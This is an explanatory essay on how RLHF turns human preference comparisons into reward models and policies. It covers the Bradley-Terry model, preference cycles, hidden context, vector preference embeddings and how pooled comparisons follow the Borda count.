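# Modelling conflicting human preferences with and without reward functions

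## How comparisons become a reward model

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and further training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. Each recorded choice is called a preference comparison. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the comparisons into a reward function, a rule that gives each answer to a prompt one number, and then trains the model to produce answers with high numbers. That one number has to represent the judgements of people who often disagree with one another, and even a single person may judge by conflicting criteria.

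RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the order: models first learn to follow instructions from example answers, then go through preference training, and then practise on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Preferences matter most where nobody can check the result. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike a question about who is president, this request has no right answer, so somebody has to choose the better poem.

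### Why people compare instead of scoring

The modern method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs without writing a reward function by hand, so they showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which clip showed the better behaviour. Comparisons were easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical pair, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

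The case for comparisons is much the same for text. Most people can tell which of two answers is better far more easily than they can write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators often have no clear way to put a number on success, that scoring takes more mental effort than comparing, and that scores vary more between annotators and with the order of the examples.

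A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. Casper and colleagues give an example in which actions of type A always look worth 1 to an evaluator. Actions of type B look worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the evaluator overlooks their value and puts it at 0. B is worth 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an early one that used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but its developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training.

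### From a choice to a score

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person picks the second answer, which adds one comparison to the dataset: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

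To get from choices to numbers, RLHF needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of it uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If one scores 1 point more than the other, its chance is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings also predicts who will win.

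Nobody observes the scores, so a network has to estimate them. Developers take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train this explicit reward model to give high probability to the choices people made, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. In the second case, training would raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's until it was the higher of the two.

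*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors produced the training comparisons and the other human data. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and learned from about 33,000 prompts to score answers that the contractors had not seen.

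Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so the level of the scores carries no meaning. Add 100 to every score, and answers at 2 and 1 move to 102 and 101. The gap is still 1 and the predicted chance is still 73%:

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c\big) - \big(r(x,y_l)+c\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The constant $c$ can differ from prompt to prompt, since each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data and by the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. The InstructGPT team fixed the level by convention, shifting all scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged 0. Such a shift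 leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but rescaling the scores does not. Doubling them turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred from 73% to 88%.

### From a score to a policy

The last step trains the language model itself, called the policy because it is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to each prompt $x$. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of high-scoring answers in small steps.

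Left to itself, this process goes wrong. The reward model has seen only a limited set of comparisons, and the policy can drift towards odd answers that score well and that no person would choose. Casper and colleagues report that language models often end up producing nonsensical text in this way. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

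$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows large when the new policy favours answers that were very unlikely under the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ penalises this divergence more heavily. Lambert notes that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026.

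The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A constant added to all scores for a prompt again makes no difference, because the rescaling removes it. The size of $\beta$, however, matters a great deal. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 1, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.25$. If that gap came from a population in which 27% of people preferred the other answer, the policy with $\beta = 0.25$ gives their preferred answer only 2% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn about this step in particular, since it can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model.

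### Where conflicting comparisons come from

People who label the same pairs of outputs often choose differently, though they agree more than the 50% of the time expected from random choices. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group who labelled none of it agreed about 77% of the time. Casper and colleagues cite rates between 63% and 77% from three projects.

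The same agreement rate can have different causes. Two labellers will agree 73% of the time if everyone holds the same view but picks the worse answer by mistake in 16% of cases, or if 84% of people firmly hold one view and 16% firmly hold the opposite. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same difference in reward between the two answers in both situations. Standard practice is to assume the first, and Halpern and colleagues observe that this treats conflicting choices as noisy readings of a common truth.

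Some of the conflict is real, and it has three main sources. One is that people have different tastes, so two readers of the goldfish poems can make opposite choices without either being mistaken.

One person may also apply several criteria. When a user asks for something potentially harmful, the most helpful answer differs from the safest one. The InstructGPT team prioritised helpfulness when collecting training data, then asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A labeller who followed both instructions could label the same pair of answers in opposite ways.

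Finally, preferences can conflict because tasks call for different standards. The InstructGPT paper mentions toxic text, which is harmful in a chatbot's answer but may be useful to someone collecting examples to train a toxicity detector.

A reward function can represent some of these conflicts because it takes both the prompt and the answer as input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, point out that the choice between a technical and a plain answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Suppose one prompt includes "I am a cardiologist" and another includes "explain this to my grandfather". Because these are different inputs, the reward model can score the technical answer higher for the first and the plain answer higher for the second.

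If those words are deleted from both prompts, all of the choices attach to a single prompt. If doctors and laypeople label the pair in equal numbers, and doctors pick the technical answer 88% of the time while laypeople pick the plain one 88% of the time, the choices split evenly. The best-fitting gap is then 0, the same as for two answers that everyone considers equally good. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not change this.

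Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choice but is not part of the reward model's input. This can include who made the choice and which criterion they used. Their main example of a hidden criterion is a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which labellers compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model fitted to the combined data is given no information about which criterion applied. They prove that the fitted model then ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule.

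Adding the context behind a preference to the reward model's input helps only if the model uses it. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 items in which every preference reverses under some alternative context, so the context alone determines the correct prediction. Existing models predicted better with the context than without it, but sometimes failed to use it fully. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on such reversals outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo. The items were synthetic and deliberately easy to judge given the context, so real conversations are likely to be harder.

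In their 2023 survey of RLHF's limits, Casper and colleagues listed the use of a single reward function for a diverse society as a "fundamental" problem, meaning one that developers could fully overcome only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

### Two meanings of "reward-free"

Several of the alternatives carry the label "reward-free", and the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

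In one usage, "reward-free" means that developers train no separate reward model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) divides RLHF into reward-based and reward-free methods this way, and counts direct preference optimisation (DPO) as reward-free because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The idea is older than language models, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hardly anyone practised it for a long time. Its appeal is largely practical, since PPO is unstable and needs several copies of the model. But DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with an implicit reward that one can calculate from the policy's probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO eliminates the reward model but retains the step that converts pairwise preferences into one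 score per answer. In the example of doctors and laypeople above, DPO's best fit would be the same gap of 0.

In the other usage, "reward-free" means that the method does not assume preferences come from a score. A general preference model takes both answers together and predicts which will win. It can predict that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which no set of scores could represent. Nash learning uses such a model to train a policy, aiming for one that wins at least half the time against any other. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this approach as fundamentally different from RLHF and DPO. A method that is reward-free in this sense can still involve training a separate network, so it may be no simpler to run than ordinary RLHF.

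Whether to drop the assumption depends on how people choose. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. The votes contained a circular component that no set of scores can reproduce and that was larger than sampling noise would explain. Xing attributes it to limited attention, with voters noticing some differences between answers and missing others, so circular votes need not mean that anyone has circular values.

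## What a single score can and cannot represent

A reward function can match people's preferences in two senses. In the weaker sense, it gives answer A a higher score than answer B whenever most people prefer A. In the stronger sense, the gap between the two scores, put through the Bradley-Terry formula, gives the share of people who prefer A. For some populations, a reward function can match every majority preference but not every percentage. For others, no reward function can do either.

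### Winners and percentages

Scores can match the majority's choice in every pair of answers only if preferences are transitive, meaning that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that transitivity is also sufficient if no pair splits exactly 50–50. They state the condition as the absence of a Condorcet cycle, a ring in which a majority prefers each answer to the next one and the last answer to the first.

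Scores cannot represent a ring, because each answer would have to score higher than the next all the way round, and the first would have to score higher than itself. If there is no ring, we can score each answer by giving it one point for every other answer it beats. Whenever A beats B, A must also beat everything that B beats, since otherwise there would be a ring. So A gets all of B's points, plus one for beating B.

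Checking every set of three is enough to tell whether there are any rings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a ring. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. By the same argument, longer rings also contain a ring of three.

The Bradley-Terry model asks for more than transitivity. Its formula implies that odds multiply. If 70% of people prefer A to B (odds of 7 to 3) and 80% prefer B to C (4 to 1), then the odds for A over C have to be 28 to 3, which is 90%. On a logarithmic scale the odds add up:

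$$\log\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} \;=\; \log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} \;+\; \log\frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)}$$

Statisticians also distinguish three looser grades of transitivity, which Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out. In the same example, they put these limits on the share of people who prefer A to C:

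| Requirement | Share preferring A to C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 70% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 80% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 90.3% exactly |

Ranking the answers requires only weak stochastic transitivity. A population in which 60% prefer A to C would have a clear ranking, but the Bradley-Terry model would still misdescribe the population's preferences.

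### Why averaging over people breaks the formula

Even if every person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the population as a whole generally doesn't. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, include a short proof. Under the Bradley-Terry model, going round a triangle of answers in one direction is exactly as probable as going round it in the other:

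$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) \;=\; P(A \succ C)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)$$

Each person's percentages satisfy this equation, but the population's percentages are averages of them and need not satisfy it. The proof uses two people, one who scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another who scores them 1, 2 and 4. Their averages violate the equation only slightly. The odds on neighbouring answers imply that the third answer beats the first 91.9% of the time, while the true figure is 91.7%.

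A single score's error grows when people differ more. Suppose half the population scores A at 4, B at 2 and C at 0, while the other half is indifferent and picks at random. Among the people with opinions, A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 98% of the time. Averaging in the indifferent half brings these down to 69%, 69% and 74%. Multiplying the odds for the first two pairs gives 83% for A over C. This population can't reach that, because the indifferent half picks A only half the time, so A's share is at most 75% however strongly the other half feels.

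A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair cannot match every preference rate exactly. Its best fit puts a gap of about 0.63 between neighbouring answers. This predicts a 65% preference between neighbours, where the true rate is 69%, and 78% between answers two places apart, where the true rate is 74%. The model ranks the answers correctly and so predicts the right winner in every pair, but the errors in the size of the gaps carry over into policy training.

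### A cycle with three groups

Getting the winners wrong takes a different kind of disagreement. Suppose a population consists of three equal groups:

- one ranks A over B over C
- one ranks B over C over A
- one ranks C over A over B

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every answer beats the next by 2 to 1, although each person's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

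The same 2-to-1 cycle can arise when people don't have complete rankings. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three types of people, who each have a firm opinion about one pair and are indifferent about the other two.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot closely fit this pattern. With odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, it predicts 4 to 1 for A over C, or 80%, but the actual share is 33%. The best-fitting scores always make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A wins two-thirds of its comparisons with B and one-third of its comparisons with C, so if each pair comes up equally often, it wins half overall. The same is true of B and C. Three equal scores match those totals, so the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for a population that saw no difference between the answers.

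Predicting 50% everywhere gives an average loss of 0.693 per comparison. A model free to predict 67% for each step around the ring would get 0.637, and more data would not eliminate the difference.

Equal scores are the best fit only because labellers compared each pair equally often. If they compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the fit would put A first, C second and B last. It would then predict that A beats C 57% of the time, when C actually beats A 67% of the time. Okahara and colleagues explain that a model fitted to wins and losses converges to the closest approximation it can express if it cannot represent the truth, and that careful experimental design doesn't guarantee that this approximation cleanly recovers the ranking part of people's preferences.

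### How likely cycles are

There are six ways to rank three answers. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated populations by dividing people among the six rankings at random, with every division equally likely, and about 6% of the populations had a cycle. If three people each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations are cyclic, or 5.6%.

A language model can give far more than three answers to a prompt, and the more answers there are, the more chances there are for a cycle. The main theorem on this assumes that each labeller independently draws a complete ranking, with all rankings equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption "impartial culture". With $n$ answers and at least three labellers,

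$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \;\geq\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so the probability approaches 1 exponentially fast. A simple argument shows why. Thirty answers contain ten separate sets of three, and under impartial culture each set has its own independent 5.6% chance of being cyclic when there are three labellers. The chance that all ten escape is 56%. With 300 answers and a hundred separate sets, it is 0.3%. These figures ignore every overlapping set of three, so the true chance of escaping is lower still.

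Impartial culture is unrealistic because some answers are better liked than others. A second theorem therefore gives each answer $i$ a positive weight $\lambda_i$. Each labeller builds a ranking from the top down, repeatedly drawing from the remaining answers with probability proportional to their weights. The probability of a cycle still approaches 1 if all the weights stay within fixed bounds, though the constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of labellers.

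Liu, Long and colleagues read too much into the theorems when they conclude that reward-based methods such as RLHF cannot fully align a model with human preferences. The theorems hold even if there is only one cycle among hundreds of answers, and scores could still rank nearly every other pair correctly.

Under the model with weights, the chance that a randomly drawn person ranks answer $i$ above answer $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\log\lambda_i$ as the score. A single score therefore describes the underlying population perfectly, and the cycles come from asking only a few of its members. The same is true under impartial culture, where the population splits 50–50 on every pair and equal scores reproduce that split. If the labellers on the panel are the only people whose preferences matter, their cycles are real and no score can represent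 them. If they stand in for a larger public, these theorems show only that small panels often produce cycles by chance.

The three-group population is different because its cycle would persist no matter how many of its members were asked. Whether real populations have such cycles is an empirical question. Liu, Long and colleagues cite one real-world cycle, which Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard documented in 2001.

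### Models that read two answers at once

The most direct way to represent a cycle is to compare answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. A pair classifier, which is one kind of general preference model, reads the prompt and both answers as a single input. For Nash learning, Munos and colleagues built one by telling a language model that it is an expert rater, showing it a text with two summaries, and asking for a 1 or a 2. The model is trained on people's choices with ordinary supervised learning. Because it makes a separate prediction for each pair, it can predict a 67% preference on every side of the three-group cycle.

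This freedom requires more computation, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. A reward model runs once per answer, but a pair classifier runs once per pair, so the number of runs needed to compare all the answers with each other grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. This matters most for systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best.

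Swapping the two answers can also change the prediction, because a language model processes text from left to right and encodes position. Developers shuffle the order during training to reduce the effect, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output remains highly asymmetric. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the results would remove the asymmetry but double the computation.

A pair classifier also doesn't solve the problem of hidden context. For the evenly mixed group of doctors and laypeople, the best prediction is still 50%, whether the model scores the answers separately or reads them together.

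### Giving each answer a vector

Zhang and colleagues wanted to represent cycles at the cost of an ordinary reward model. Their general preference embedding model gives each answer a vector, which is a list of numbers, in place of a single score. In the smallest version, answer $i$ has two numbers, $(a_i, b_i)$, and the log-odds that it beats answer $j$ are

$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

The comparison score is the area of the parallelogram formed by the two answers' vectors when they are drawn from the same point. Its sign depends on whether the turn from the first vector to the second is clockwise or counterclockwise. Swapping the answers flips the sign, so the two win probabilities always add up to 1 and the order of presentation makes no difference. An answer compared with itself scores 0, which corresponds to a win probability of 50%.

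Longer vectors work the same way. The model takes the numbers two at a time, computes the area for each couple, and adds the areas up. In matrix notation:

$$s(i \succ j) = \langle R\,v_i,\; v_j\rangle, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

For longer vectors, this 2-by-2 block repeats along the diagonal of $R$. The matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry, so $s(i \succ j) = -s(j \succ i)$.

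The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second number is 1 for every answer. The formula then becomes $a_i - a_j$, the difference between two scores. All the answers lie on a straight line, so at least one of them must have the highest score.

When answers are represented as arrows on a circle, none has to rank last. For example, A could be at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240. For arrows of length $\ell$, the formula gives log-odds of $\ell^2$ times the sine of the angle from the first answer to the second. That angle is 120 degrees from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, and its sine is 0.866. Setting $\ell^2 = 0.80$ makes all three log-odds 0.693, the logarithm of 2, so each answer beats the next by 2 to 1.

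Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of this kind can represent any pattern of preferences among $n$ answers, and that $2n$ numbers per answer are enough. In their proof, half of the numbers identify the answer, with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, and the other half store its log-odds against every answer, divided by two. Applying the formula to two such vectors takes the entry for that pair from each and combines the two into the full log-odds.

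That construction in effect stores the whole table of results in the vectors. It shows that the model can express any cycle, but it doesn't guarantee that training on a limited number of comparisons will find the right vectors. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained used only two to eight numbers per answer. A language model takes the prompt and one answer as input and outputs the vector, and another component sets the weight of each pair of numbers based on the prompt. Comparing a hundred answers then takes a hundred runs of the language model, plus arithmetic that takes little compute.

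### How the vector model performed

On four small datasets of cyclic preferences, the vector model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted between 50% and 63%. Both started from the same 2-billion-parameter language model. The result confirms the mathematics more than it tests the method, because when three answers form a cycle, no set of scores can get more than two of the three winners right, so the reward model could not have scored above 67%.

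RewardBench is a more ordinary test, in which a model picks the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning tasks. With the 2-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 74.9% with scores to 82.3% with vectors. Almost all of the gain came from chat and reasoning, and safety didn't improve. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose only from 90.6% to 91.9%, and results on safety and reasoning fell slightly. The vector averages given here are the best among four vector lengths, though the other lengths also beat the Bradley-Terry model. At the larger size, versions that left out the prompt-dependent weights or a normalisation step averaged between 90.2% and 91.6%, so these design details mattered about as much as the choice between scores and vectors.

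It is also unclear how these gains relate to cycles. Each RewardBench item is a single pair, and two scores can always order a pair correctly. The improvement may come from cyclic patterns in the training data that had distorted the scores, or from a more flexible output layer. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train a policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They tried two training methods, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) and their own general preference optimisation (GPO), for three rounds each. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, measured how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the trained policy's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, AlpacaEval also reports a win rate that corrects for length. After the third round the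 results, in per cent, were as follows:

| Size of preference model and training method | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, vectors | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 36.1 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 37.7 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 |

In every row, the policy trained with the vector model had the higher raw win rate but the lower length-controlled win rate. A second judge, GPT-4o mini, produced the same pattern. Policies trained with the vector model wrote longer answers, in the most extreme case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may capture the value of thorough answers that cover several aspects of a request. That is possible, but the policy with the longest answers also did worst on MT-Bench,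 a separate test that GPT-4 grades out of 10. It scored 7.5, compared with 8.3 for its Bradley-Terry counterpart and 8.0 for the untrained starting model. In a trial that corrected for length during training, the two approaches tied at a length-controlled win rate of about 45.5% after one round.

### Where the test cycles came from

Zhang and colleagues built the cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model rated answers on four criteria: instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They searched these ratings, rather than people's choices, for sets of answers that would form a cycle if the criterion changed from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty.

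One prompt in UltraFeedback asks for the history of an arts centre in Mississippi, and three answers to it have these ratings:

| | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Answer B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Answer C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. No single criterion produces this cycle, because each column is a set of scores. Adding up the columns doesn't produce it either, since C totals 17 points, A 14 and B 13. The cycle appears only when someone changes the criterion between comparisons and doesn't record the change in the data. A reward model that received the criterion as part of its input could represent all of these choices with ordinary scores.

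Zhang and colleagues present this example as evidence that cycles can occur even when the criteria stay the same, but at most it illustrates how a group's preferences could form a cycle when each person's preferences are consistent. They say that "some evaluators" would prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that "others" would prefer C to A because C is more thorough. These imagined evaluators are different people with different priorities, and the paper reports no actual votes.

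### Do individual people choose in circles?

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky, gives the classic evidence that one person's preferences can form a cycle. Tversky offered students pairs of gambles from a series of five, in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Between neighbouring gambles, the chances looked almost the same, and students tended to choose the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the difference in chances was obvious, and some of the same students chose the better chance. These students tended to prefer each gamble to the next one in the series, but they preferred the last to the first.

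This is a switch of criteria, much like the one in the UltraFeedback datasets, except that real people made it. The experiment doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because Tversky chose its eight participants from eighteen students after a preliminary test suggested that those eight were prone to it.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober replied in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), which reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than twenty other studies. Participants in such experiments choose between the same two options many times, and their choices vary. Researchers had usually treated the option a person chose more than half the time as the one they preferred, and then looked for cycles in those preferences. This method can find a cycle even when the person's ranking is consistent on each occasion, because rankings that change with mood or from one moment to the next can combine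 into a cycle, just as the rankings of three groups can.

In extreme cases, the percentages can show that a cycle did not come from consistent rankings alone. Any strict ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture of such rankings, the percentages agreeing with each statement add up to at most 200. The three-group cycle, with two-thirds agreeing with each statement, is exactly at that limit. A cycle with 75% agreeing with each would add up to 225, so at least some of the choices in it could not have come from consistent rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues found that data from many of the studies designed to provoke intransitive choices were compatible with a mixture of consistent rankings. Their reply doesn't rule out circular preferences in individuals, but it implies that proving them takes much stronger evidence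 than a cycle in the averages.

Okahara and colleagues describe differences between the comparisons themselves, including mixtures of several consistent rankings, as a common explanation for intransitive data across fields. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to language models, whose repeated choices can also be circular, and proposes that a model may be switching between several coherent rankings. Limited attention, which Xing suggested as the cause of the circular votes in Chatbot Arena, could also produce circular choices without circular values.

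*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, treats preference cycles as inconsistencies to find and limit before they dominate training. If a cycle contradicts a trusted reward model, the pipeline corrects the offending labels or gives them less weight, and the final model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On subjective questions, this combined human and AI process reached 84% agreement, compared with 76% for human labels alone. We would expect higher agreement if the pipeline removed careless mistakes, but also if it overruled a group of people who consistently preferred something else.

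## What happens when disagreeing people's comparisons are pooled

Fitting one Bradley-Terry reward function to the comparisons of people who disagree settles their disagreements by some rule, even if nobody chose that rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, write the value of an answer as $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the answer and $z$ is the hidden context. Besides the labeller and the criterion, $z$ can include the day of the week or a random slip of judgement. The reward model learns only how often one answer beats another across all contexts:

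$$p(a,b) = P_z\big(u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big)$$

Ties count as half a win.

### Why the fit follows the Borda count

The rule takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put it forward in the eighteenth century as a way to run elections. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. With comparisons instead of ballots, an answer's Borda count is its average share of wins over the $n$ answers in the set:

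$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

The proof rests on the same fact as the fit to the three-group cycle: the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted wins equal its observed wins. Raising an answer's score slightly improves the fit on comparisons it won and worsens the fit on those it lost, and only at that point do the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b) = \mathrm{Borda}(a)$$

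The left-hand side is the win rate the model predicts for an answer with score $r(a)$. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, because the answer faces the same opponents whatever its score. So if A has a higher Borda count than B, it must also have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Zermelo assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true, but the argument works for any pattern of preferences, including cycles.

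Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. Each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its value was that number. From 0.8 upwards, its value was double the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. The average value rises all the way to 1, but the Borda count peaks at 90% just below 0.8 and is only 55% at 1, because the risky alternatives lose half the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

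The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models score millions of answers with the same parameters, so they can only approximate the rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model which adds up fixed features of an answer can score one answer below another even when every labeller prefers the first, which cannot happen with an exact Borda count.

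### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how pooling can harm a minority. A company's chatbot helps high-school students apply to college, and the company asks its customers to compare answers. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else.

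To put numbers on it, let 20% of students gain 10 from reading about the grant, and let the other 80% lose 1 because the information wastes their time. The average gain is

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 1.2$$

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores it 1.39 points lower than the answer that leaves it out. Policy training then exaggerates the difference. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.25$, the trained chatbot mentions the grant 0.4% of the time.

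This assumes that students always pick the answer that is worth more to them. If they chose with Bradley-Terry noise, high-income students would pick the grant answer 27% of the time. Its overall share would rise to about 42%, so it would still lose.

The trouble goes beyond majorities outvoting minorities. Borda count can depart from the average even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair, as in another of their examples:

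| Answer | Value to each person | Average value | Share of wins against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40 and has by far the highest average. But B beats C by 90 to 10, and this large margin gives B a higher Borda count than A.

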